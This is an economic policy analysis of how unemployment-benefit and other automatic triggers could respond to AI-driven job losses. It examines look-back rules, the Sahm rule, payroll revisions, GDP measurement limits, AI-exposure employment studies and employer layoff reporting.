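Congress has often been late to enact temporary extensions of unemployment benefits. It enacted the 1991 program eight months after the recession had ended, and the 2002 program also followed the end of a recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014). Congress enacted the 2008 program before the recession ended, but had to extend it in 11 separate laws. The program lapsed three times in 2010, once for seven weeks, and many people who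 had stopped filing claims had to apply again. After pandemic unemployment benefits lapsed for only a few days in December 2020, about 185,000 Californians could not resume their claims until March.

Despite these interruptions, the Great Recession's emergency program paid out $230 billion through 2013, compared with $29.5 billion from Extended Benefits.

The number of weeks of benefits the emergency program offered depended on each state's unemployment rate, and later revisions showed that some states had offered more or fewer weeks than the corrected rate would have justified. A national trigger would be less exposed to this problem because the national unemployment rate is revised little after publication. Congdon and Vroman explain that economists used the state errors to measure the effect of longer benefits, and estimated that extending them from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment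 rate by 0.3 percentage points or less. The small effect is reassuring for trigger design, because a policy that greatly increased unemployment could keep itself switched on.

### Claimants missing from the insured rate

Since a change in the law in 1980, the insured unemployment rate has excluded people who receive extended benefits. When someone uses up their 26 weeks of regular benefits and moves to an extension, the rate falls just as it would if they had found a job. That fall can help to switch extended benefits off.

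Extended benefits ended in Minnesota in December 2020 because the official insured unemployment rate, which excludes people on extensions, had fallen to 4.80 percent, below the 5 percent threshold. Bell and colleagues calculated that the rate would have been 7.41 percent with those people included, and that this broader rate was rising. More than 25,000 people received extended benefits in the final week. By April 2021, the benefits had ended early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been collecting them. Some of those people could move to the emergency program after Congress renewed it, so the number who lost all support is unknown.

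The total unemployment rate includes long-term unemployed people for as long as they keep looking for work, but it triggered extended benefits only in states that had adopted it as a trigger. Alabama had not, and its benefits ended on September 26, 2020. Three weeks later, the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) put the state's total unemployment rate at 7.0 percent, two and a half times its level a year earlier. Those figures satisfied the optional 6.5 percent test, so benefits would have continued under it.

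### Why the look-back ends benefits when unemployment stays high

Suppose a state's unemployment rate has been 4 percent for years, then jumps to 8 percent in January of year 1 and stays there. The table applies the total-rate tests to the three months ending in March of each year.

| Year | Unemployment rate | One year earlier | Two years earlier | Higher of the two ratios | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
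| 1 | 8.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 200 percent | 20 |
| 2 | 8.0 percent | 8.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 200 percent | 20 |
| 3 | 8.0 percent | 8.0 percent | 8.0 percent | 100 percent | 0 |

The extension ends in year 3, although unemployment is as high as it was when the extension began. The insured rate would fail the required test at about the same time, because the average of the previous two years would have risen to match it.

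Extended benefits ended in California in May 2012, when the state's total unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, and nearly 100,000 people stopped receiving them. California would have passed the look-back only if its rate in one of the comparison years had been 9.9 percent or lower. The only test without a look-back requires an insured rate of 6 percent, and California's was 3.89 percent. That rate would have been about 7.56 percent if it had included people on extensions, so the benefits ended because of both the look-back and the exclusion of those people from the insured rate.

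Congress anticipated the problem. A law of December 2010 temporarily let states compare their unemployment rates with those of the previous three years instead of two, but this only delays the end of benefits by a year, to year 4 in the example.

The fault would be much more serious if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. Someone laid off in year 3 would find it as hard to get a new job as someone laid off in year 1, but would get 20 fewer weeks of support. A state could fail the look-back even if its unemployment kept rising. A state at 8.0 percent would have to reach 8.8 percent within two years to pass, so it would fail at 8.7 percent.

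Bell and colleagues cite research suggesting that the look-back arose mainly because seasonally adjusting each state's weekly claims was expensive. Comparing the same weeks in different years makes adjustment unnecessary. That reason does not apply to the total unemployment rate, which is already seasonally adjusted. A better argument for the look-back is that, without it, a state where unemployment is always high might pay extended benefits permanently.

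A federal advisory council nevertheless called such comparisons "not helpful" in 1994, because they made the benefits start too late and end too early. In *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese also recommend removing them. One condition in Wyden's 2025 bill depends only on the current level of unemployment, so benefits in the example would continue in year 3.

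### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule, which is triggered when the average unemployment rate is 0.5 percentage points above its recent low, does not depend on each state choosing to adopt it. In 2008, it would have been triggered almost a year before California's extended benefits began. A simpler trigger in a House bill from January 2008 would have extended benefits when the number of unemployed people was at least 1 million higher than a year earlier. In the recessions the Congressional Research Service examined, that condition was first met three to five months after the recession began.

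Because the rule responds so quickly, it can give false alarms, as it did in August 2024, when the latest unemployment rate was only 4.3 percent. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, and the rule does not distinguish them from people who have been laid off. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, criticized several Democratic bills that would have started paying recession benefits under such conditions.

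Under Sahm's proposal, the false alarm would have triggered payments of 0.7 percent of GDP, or about $200 billion, to all adults whether or not they had lost a job. A false alarm in Extended Benefits costs much less, because the money goes only to people who have used up their regular benefits, and there are fewer of them when jobs are easy to find. A program that pays only unemployed people can therefore use a more sensitive trigger than one that pays everyone.

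The Sahm rule handles a permanent rise better than the look-back does, at least at first. Sahm proposed further annual payments if unemployment rose by at least 2 points in total, as it does in the example of a jump from 4 to 8 percent. She wanted to avoid a repeat of early 2013, when the last broad tax cut of the Great Recession expired with unemployment still 2.7 points above its pre-recession level.

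If AI pushed unemployment up slowly, by 0.4 points a year, the average unemployment rate would never be 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months. Unemployment could rise from 4 to 8 percent over ten years without meeting that threshold and triggering payments. The Extended Benefits tests would eventually trigger benefits, because they also require unemployment to reach a certain level and compare it with a rate from up to two years earlier.

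Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Automatic Stabilizers*, combine the two approaches. They propose payments to households that start after unemployment rises by 0.5 points and continue until it falls below 5 percent. If unemployment stayed at 8 percent, the payments would continue indefinitely. This design avoids the fault in the look-back, but the government would need a way to fund the payments permanently.

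### Is unemployment insurance the right tool for AI job losses?

The case for relying on unemployment insurance is that nobody knows whose jobs AI will take. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that no one should train as a radiologist, but the job is now more popular than ever. Special subsidies for radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and pays people who lose their jobs for any reason, so the government does not have to predict which occupations will lose jobs.

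According to research that Congdon and Vroman review, unemployment insurance offset about two-fifths of the shortfall in GDP during the Great Recession, and extended benefits accounted for almost half of that effect. When households ran out of benefits, their poverty rate rose by 13 percentage points.

A timely trigger is of little use if state agencies can't pay people, and supporters concede that the system needs repair. *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the worker advocacy group NELP, reports that state agencies entered the pandemic with old technology and funding at a 50-year low. They then had to set up three new programs, and by the time they were paying benefits, organized criminals had learned how to steal the money. NELP wants Congress to fix the system before AI causes widespread job losses.

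Equitable Growth agrees with much of this but doubts that repairs would be enough. Unemployment insurance was designed to support people through temporary job loss, not a restructuring of the labor market. It generally excludes freelancers and gig workers, along with many new graduates and part-time workers who have not earned enough to qualify. Some states also pay small benefits for a short time, with a maximum of 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. Extended benefits are normally limited to half the regular amount, so a trigger that adds 13 weeks elsewhere would add only 6 in those three states.

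Much of the disagreement is about whether displaced workers will find other jobs. The Argument points out that industrial robots reduced employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, because most people found other work. One reader objected that people would not find other work if AI could do any job for less than it costs to support a person. Even without the look-back, each worker's benefits would run out. They would last 46 weeks in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits and the maximum 20-week extension. That may be long enough to find a job in a recession, but it would not support someone whose skills no longer had a market.

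## Payroll counts, GDP and productivity: first estimates and later corrections

The unemployment rate falls when people stop looking for work, so a trigger might use the number of jobs instead. The payroll count in the monthly jobs report, which comes from a separate survey of employers, falls when jobs disappear, even if the people who held them stop looking for work. The count is published as quickly as the unemployment rate, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it far more. In February 2026, the Bureau removed almost 900,000 jobs from its count for March 2025, 11 months earlier.

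### From the employer survey to the tax records

Each month the Bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It publishes a first estimate about three weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) reports that about 60 percent of participating employers had replied in time for the first estimate in 2024. The second estimate, a month later, used replies from 89 percent of them, and the third, a month after that, used replies from 91 percent. Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down.

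Successive revisions can also move an estimate in opposite directions. The first estimate for September 2026 was a gain of 29,000 jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2026) raised to 60,000 in November. A month later the estimate was cut to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that the loss of 6,000 jobs first reported for November could easily be revised to a gain. A trigger that responded to any monthly loss would have fired on December 4, when it was still unclear whether employment had fallen.

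The third estimate, published two months after the first, includes late replies but still lacks data from employers who never reply. The share of selected employers who take part fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. The survey also misses new businesses, so the Bureau estimates openings and closures with a model based on past patterns. This model can make the first estimates less accurate when the economy is changing fast. If AI caused an unusual wave of closures, the model might miss part of it. Since February 2026 the Bureau has fed current survey replies into the model every month, which should reduce this risk.

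A fuller count comes from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers must file, but it appears about five months after a quarter ends. Berger (2026) noted in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that in late August 2026 the payroll survey ran to July, but the tax records stopped at December 2025. Once a year the Bureau corrects the survey's March figure to match these records, a step known as benchmarking. It announces a preliminary correction in August or September and applies the final one the following February.

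| Reference month | Preliminary correction | Final correction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 (−0.5 percent) | −598,000 (−0.4 percent) |
| March 2025 | −911,000 (−0.6 percent) | −862,000 (−0.5 percent) |
| March 2026 | −79,000 (−0.1 percent) | Due February 2027 |

The 2024 figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025, 2026) gives the preliminary figures for 2025 and 2026. *The Employment Situation* (2026), also from the bureau, gives the final figure for 2025 and a seasonally adjusted correction of −898,000. The average correction over the previous ten years was 0.2 percent, so the 2025 correction was unusually large. The preliminary figure for 2026 is much smaller.

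The Bureau spreads each correction evenly over the year up to March. For 2025, it subtracted about 75,000 jobs from each month's growth, starting with April 2024, so some of the original figures went uncorrected for 21 months. If AI had eliminated 75,000 jobs a month during that year, an error of this size could have hidden the entire loss. There is no sign that AI caused the actual error. The Bureau's early research suggested that some employers had reported more staff to the survey than to the tax authorities, and that employers who ignored the survey had fewer staff than those who answered it.

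The Bureau does not change its official counts when it announces the preliminary correction, so from September 9, 2025, to February 11, 2026, those counts included about 900,000 jobs that the Bureau expected to remove. OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve governor Chris Waller, anticipating the final correction, said the labor market did not "remotely look" healthy and urged colleagues to cut interest rates. People could allow for the expected correction in this way, but an automatic rule tied to the official count would have had to wait until February.

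A trigger based only on employment in the industries most exposed to AI would be subject to larger errors. The preliminary correction for the information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, was −2.3 percent for March 2025 and +3.0 percent for March 2026. First estimates could therefore show employment in that sector falling by 3 percent in a year when it did not fall.

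### A trigger that would have missed the job losses of summer 2025

Suppose a law expanded retraining whenever the average monthly change in payrolls over three months was negative. The table shows how later corrections changed the figures for the summer of 2025, in thousands of jobs.

| Month | First estimate | As of September 5, 2025 | As of January 2026 | As corrected in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
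| June | +147 | −13 | −13 | −20 |
| July | +73 | +79 | +72 | +64 |
| August | +22 | +22 | −26 | −70 |
| Average | +81 | +29 | +11 | −9 |

When August's first estimate came out on September 5, the average was a gain of 29,000, based on the figures in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Employment-Population Ratio Stays the Same, Earnings Grow Slightly* (2025), so the trigger would not have fired. It still would not have fired after the two routine monthly revisions, which lowered the average gain to 11,000. Only the February correction turned the average into a loss, five months after the trigger should have fired. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.7 in that time.

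The rule would have been triggered in December 2025, more than three months late, when the Bureau published steep job losses for October. Most of those losses came from federal employees who had accepted an offer to resign, a reason unrelated to AI.

The corrected average of −9,000 is uncertain. The Bureau treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, and it will correct these months again in February 2027 to match the tax records for March 2026. If the preliminary correction holds, it will lower each month's figure by about 7,000 more jobs. A lower threshold, such as an average loss of 100,000 jobs, would be less sensitive to these corrections, but it would not have been met in the summer of 2025 even on the corrected figures.

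### The dismissal of the commissioner

One report accounts for most of the difference between the table's first and second columns. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) cut the estimated job gain for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. These were the steepest downward revisions since the pandemic, according to Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025). Nearly half of the change came from government employment, mostly in state and local education, where employers often report late.

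President Donald Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He accused her of manipulating the figures for political ends but offered no evidence. A photograph in California Insider's *US Job Growth Weaker Than First Reported* shows him in the Oval Office six days later, holding up a poster that accused the Bureau of overestimating job growth under President Biden by nearly 1.5 million.

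Later figures supported the revisions. The Bureau lowered both months further, to a gain of 13,000 in May and a loss of 20,000 in June. It also kept publishing unwelcome numbers after the dismissal, including the preliminary correction of −911,000 in September. The episode is evidence that the Bureau came under political pressure, but not that the pressure changed its figures.

No tax or benefit depended on the August report. If a payroll figure could trigger a tax on AI companies, those companies would have a financial reason to dispute the figure, and a government that opposed the tax would have a reason to replace the people who produce the figure. Large revisions make such disputes more likely, because anyone who dislikes the latest number can point to an earlier one.

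### GDP, productivity and labor's share

Payroll counts show how many people have jobs, but not whether AI is making the economy more productive or who receives the gains. For that, governments use quarterly figures for GDP, labor productivity (output per hour worked) and labor's share of income, the part workers receive as pay and benefits.

| Figure | First published | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
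| GDP | About a month after the quarter ends | One and two months later, then every September |
| Labor productivity and labor's share | Five to six weeks after the quarter ends | About a month later, then whenever the underlying data change |

A fall in output that began in early January would first appear in the GDP estimate at the end of April, almost four months later. A rule that required two weak quarters could not be triggered until the end of July. A government shutdown can add to the delay, as in 2025, when one pushed the first estimate for the third quarter from October 30 to December 23.

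Revisions to GDP growth are large compared with its usual rate. On average, the estimate of a quarter's annualized growth changes by about 0.6 percentage points between the first and third estimates, and by more than one point between the first estimate and the latest figures. GDP that was first estimated to have grown at a 1 percent rate could therefore turn out to have shrunk.

Productivity figures combine errors from two sources, because their growth is approximately

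growth in output − growth in hours worked.

If output grows by 2.5 percent and hours by 1.0 percent, productivity grows by 1.5 percent. If the annual payroll correction then lowers employment growth by 0.5 percentage points, as it did for the year to March 2025, productivity growth rises to 2.0 percent. This assumes that the workers removed from the count had been credited with average hours and that the output figure stays the same. A trigger meant to detect an AI productivity boom could therefore fire because of a correction to the job count.

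Such errors can run in the same direction for years, as they have in Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Better Statistics, Better Government* (2026) found that first estimates since 2007 implied average GDP growth of 0.76 percent a year, compared with 1.34 percent after revision. A British trigger for weak growth would have been prone to false alarms, whereas the American payroll trigger failed to fire. Averaging over more quarters would not have removed the British error, because it kept recurring in the same direction.

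Britain has also had trouble with its Labour Force Survey, the source of its unemployment rate. The response rate fell to about 17 percent in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates from that October until February 2024. A British trigger tied to the survey would have had no official figure from it for several months, whereas the American payroll figures were misleading but available.

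### AI's effects outside the national accounts

Even a fully revised GDP figure can miss much of what AI does. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics show an economic transformation only after a long delay, because statisticians first have to update their classifications, data collection and sometimes their concepts.

National accounts record subscriptions to AI services but not the value people get from free versions. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than 4 percent of users were paying for it. Free use generates no wages and little tax, so omitting its value does not distort a trigger based on jobs or tax revenue, but it would distort one that used GDP to judge how much people were gaining from AI.

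GDP can miss AI investment when the inputs are imported. When an American company buys $10 billion of foreign chips for a data center, investment rises by $10 billion, but so do imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. The purchase adds nothing to GDP, although the country has much more computing power. Coyle and Poquiz add that the data centers behind one AI service may be in several countries, which makes it hard to assign the investment and output to any of them.

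Imports can also make a fall in labor's share look smaller. Suppose a British company has annual sales of £100 million, pays £60 million in wages and keeps the rest as profit. It replaces a third of its staff with an AI service that costs £20 million a year. If the supplier is British and has almost no employees, labor's share across the two companies falls from 60 to 40 percent. If the supplier is American, the £20 million counts as an import and is not part of British output. Labor's share is then £40 million out of £80 million, or 50 percent, a fall of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

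Quality change is a problem because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a tax adviser starts using AI and gives much better advice for the same fee, real output should rise, but measured output stays the same unless the price index counts the improvement as a price cut. Statistical agencies can make such adjustments for cars, whose features are easy to list, but Coyle and Poquiz find almost no official work on adjusting for services improved by AI. Labor's share avoids this problem because it compares wages and output in current prices and needs no price index.

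Changes in business processes are harder still to see. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. If national accounts had existed then, they would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not the move from home workshops to factories. AI can even reduce recorded output while making people better off. If a chatbot correctly tells patients that they don't need to see a doctor, the appointments they would have had no longer count toward output. Statistical agencies often measure the output of public services by its cost, so an office that does the same work for 20 percent less money may appear to produce 20 percent less.

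This makes it harder to tell AI's effects from an ordinary recession by looking for rising unemployment together with faster growth. If AI eliminates jobs and removes transactions from the accounts, unemployment will rise while measured growth slows, as in a recession. Coyle and Poquiz think total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts, so the two cases may be hardest to distinguish early on, when a trigger would be most useful.

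Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to collect data on the AI services firms buy, the tasks workers do and the time those tasks take. Existing surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much. In the meantime, Coyle and Poquiz suggest watching national electricity output, which is easy to measure and rises as data centers use more power. Electricity output would help track the amount of computing, but not its effect on workers.

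The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted new international rules for calculating GDP, the 2025 System of National Accounts, in March 2025, and countries aim to implement them in 2029 or 2030. The new rules list AI as a separate type of software and treat data as an asset, usually valued at the cost of producing it. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029.

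The new standard could set off a trigger because it counts as investment the data that companies produce for their own use, which raises measured output but leaves wages unchanged. If wages are 60 percent of output and the change adds 2 percent to output, labor's share falls to 58.8 percent without any worker losing pay. That drop would set off a trigger with a threshold of 59 percent unless the law specified which version of the accounts to use.

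## Attempts to measure AI's own effect on jobs

Jobs, output and unemployment change for many reasons, so the official figures alone cannot show that AI caused a change. Some of the proposed triggers depend on whether AI was the cause. OpenAI's automatic supports would expand with disruption caused by AI, and the Transition Wages in Wyden's October draft are for workers whom AI has displaced.

Researchers and governments have tried to isolate AI's effect on employment by comparing jobs AI can do with jobs it can't, by asking employers why they are cutting staff, and by measuring how much businesses use AI. Employers' statements appear soonest but are the least reliable.

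### Scoring how exposed a job is

An occupation is *exposed* to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or speed them up. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a database that lists the tasks of about 800 US occupations. In a widely used scheme from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could at least double the speed of the work on its own, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four tasks that take equal time and score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an average exposure of 0.625.

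This score describes what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In March 2026 Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a score called *observed exposure*, which also requires that people use Anthropic's model Claude for a task often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does without a person's help count in full, and tasks that a person and Claude do together count half. The two scores differ widely for computer and mathematical occupations, where language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none.

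The 2023 scores reflect what language models could do early that year, so an indicator that still used them would count as safe some jobs that AI can now do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with figures for 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure grew as the models improved. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent on average in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most. It rose by 3 percent in the quarter where exposure grew least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15 percent. But each update to the scores moves some occupations from one group to the other, so an indicator used as a trigger can jump even if no employer has hired or dismissed anyone.

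### The payroll study and its 33-month wait

After scoring occupations by their exposure to AI, researchers compare how employment has changed in the more exposed and less exposed groups. The comparison cancels out a recession that hits both groups equally, but not a shock that hits office jobs harder, because many exposed jobs are office jobs. It also misses any effect of AI that both groups share. If laid-off programmers take restaurant jobs that other people would have had, the harm spreads to the less exposed group and the measured gap shrinks.

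The best-known study of this kind uses records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), published on August 26, 2025, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other occupations since generative AI came into wide use. The estimate allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm. This first detection in ordinary payroll employment came almost 33 months after the release of ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, on November 30, 2022. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 500-fold in another 33 months.

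Most of the 33 months was the time the gap took to open and the time researchers took to look for it; little was publication lag. The three economists published a revision on August 12, 2026, with data up to June, so the newest figures were about six weeks old. Their Canaries Dashboard now updates the main results every month, and Richardson announced in *Canaries Dashboard* that ADP's research arm would also report on it monthly. A second technology with the same effect would be easier to detect because the data and the method already exist.

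The gap kept growing, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026 on the same measure, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision. They found no widespread job losses across the economy and no comparable gap for experienced workers. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

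The 19 percent gap reflects both a fall in employment in the most exposed occupations and growth in the others, so it is larger than the share of jobs lost. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 81 percent, of what it would have been if it had kept pace. If it had not changed, the gap would still have been 9 percent. A trigger with a threshold of 8 percent could fire even if employment in exposed occupations had not fallen, so a law might also need to require such a fall.

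The law would also have to specify the method. The figure for summer 2025 was 13 percent in the first version and 15 percent on the measure used in the revision, so a threshold of 14 percent would have been met only on the second. After improvements to the data processing, the estimates that account for firms' overall hiring still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the researchers' choices.

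### Did AI open the gap?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. If young people in exposed occupations were already falling behind in early 2022, something other than chatbots must have started the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trends predate generative AI and that the gap shrinks when they control for education. They reply that the relative position of exposed young workers had only returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and that it fell below that level afterwards. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and higher interest rates, and it kept widening well after rates peaked.

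Another doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the comparison with the official household survey and found a later result compatible in size with the payroll figure, although the definitions and timing differ. The gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients.

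There is good evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators, not causal estimates. A trigger that starts preparations, such as planning for retraining, could reasonably use this gap. A tax meant to make AI companies pay for damage they have caused would need stronger evidence.

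Massenkoff and McCrory instead used unemployment data from the household survey that produces the official rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no observed exposure. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A rise of that size, confined to a quarter of the workforce, would add 0.25 points to the national rate, half the increase needed to trigger Sahm's rule.

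In practice the method might not be that quick, because the estimate is an average over the whole period since late 2022, which would dilute a recent jump. If unemployment among exposed workers had risen by 3 points in the last 12 months of a 39-month period, the average rise would have been just over 0.9 points, which is slightly too small to detect. A trigger could use only the latest months, but the smaller sample would make the result noisier.

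The household survey also records an unemployed person's occupation from their last job, so it has none for people looking for their first job, whom a hiring slowdown hurts most. To get around this, Massenkoff and McCrory counted how often 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs. The monthly rate of starting a job in an exposed occupation was 14 percent lower than in 2022, which was only just statistically significant, and they found no such fall for older workers. Some of the young people might have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the paper on March 8 because the chart of these job starts had the labels of the two groups reversed. Readers of the first version could have concluded that hiring had slowed in the occupations with little exposure to AI.

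National studies can also find no effect on employment while a narrow market is already changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a study of an online freelance platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Clients hire freelancers one job at a time and can stop without laying anyone off, so the transmission lag is short. Freelance platforms could therefore give early warning, but such a small fall in one trade would not justify a national program.

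### Layoff notices and a box that nobody ticked

Employers know why they are cutting jobs, and some have to tell the government in advance. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). New York's version applies to companies with 50 or more employees. It requires 90 days' notice, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). It covers layoffs of 25 or more full-time workers if they are at least a third of the site's staff, and any layoff of 250 or more. An indicator based on these notices has a negative publication lag, because the state can learn in January about jobs that will disappear in April.

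In March 2025, New York added a question to its layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that about a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

Even honest answers would miss much of what the payroll study found. A company does not have to file a notice when it stops recruiting graduates, does not replace people who leave, or lays off ten people at a time at a large site.

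### Announced job cuts

Companies give a different answer in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. It published its November 2026 count on December 3, a day before the official jobs report. Employers announced 75,321 cuts that month (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28 percent of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

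*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, reports 20,992 announced job cuts attributed to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. It gives a total of 142,393 for the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. That total was 160 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 55,000 in the same months of 2025. During much of that time, employers in New York did not mention automation in any of the layoff notices they filed.

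A monthly count that can rise 16-fold is hard to use in a trigger. A trigger set at 10,000 AI-related cuts a month would have been far from firing in October and would have fired in November. Averaging over several months would smooth the count, but the dates would still be misleading because companies announce plans long before they carry them out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Some of the affected workers may keep their jobs for another four years, and the company may change its plans.

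The total is also small. If all 142,393 people had lost their jobs at once and found no others, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Blumenfeld notes that announced cuts for all reasons were 41 percent lower than in the first 11 months of 2025. AI's share of cuts can therefore rise partly because other cuts fell, so a trigger should use the number of AI-related cuts rather than their share.

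### Why employers blame AI too much or too little

Companies have several reasons not to mention AI on a government form. Replacing people with software [can harm] a company's reputation, as *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out. Companies can also take decades to reorganize around a new technology, and by then a manager may see no direct connection between the software and a particular layoff.

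When companies announce job cuts to investors, they can instead have an incentive to overstate AI's role, because AI sounds better than falling sales or having hired too many people, and nobody checks. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not support the employers' explanations. Some companies may also blame AI sincerely but prematurely, if they cut staff because they expect AI to take over the work later.

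There is often no single right count of the layoffs AI caused. Suppose an insurer loses customers, lays off 100 claims clerks and uses AI to cope with the remaining work. Without AI it might have laid off 60 of them, and without the loss of customers perhaps 30. Depending on the definition, AI caused 40 of the layoffs, all 100 or none. If these reports triggered a tax on AI, companies that use AI would also have a reason to report fewer cases, while workers seeking Transition Wages would want their employer to blame AI.

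### Quarterly reports under the Warner-Hawley bill

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia), would replace voluntary statements with mandatory quarterly reports. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due" to AI, and how many they had hired or were retraining because of it. The Labor Department would decide which private companies must also report.

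The bill would require employers to count positions they decided not to refill because of AI, which would capture some of the hiring slowdown that layoff notices miss. It would not capture jobs that a growing company would have created without AI, since nobody ever held them. Employers would also report hiring, so the bill would give a net figure, unlike Challenger's count of AI-related cuts.

Employers would have 30 days after the end of a quarter to file, and the Labor Department would publish a report within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff on January 2 would appear in a published figure by May 30, almost five months later. The bill's wording may lengthen the delay, because each report summarizes the disclosures that employers submitted during the quarter, and employers would normally file their January to March figures in April. Under a literal reading, those figures would go in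 the second-quarter report, due on August 29. The publication lag would then be 151 days instead of 60. Congress could remove the extra three months by changing a few words.

### How many businesses use AI

AI can't replace workers at a company that doesn't use it, so a measure of AI use might provide an earlier signal than any count of jobs. Every two weeks the Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, and each business answers once every 12 weeks. For the two weeks ending on October 4, 2026, the Bureau collected answers from October 5 to 18 and published them on October 22, a publication lag of 18 days (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

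In the two weeks to November 1, 25.0 percent of businesses said they had used AI, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) recounts that 3.7 percent of businesses said yes when the Bureau first asked in September 2023, and about 10 percent did by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18 percent because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. A trigger set at 15 percent would have fired because of the new wording.

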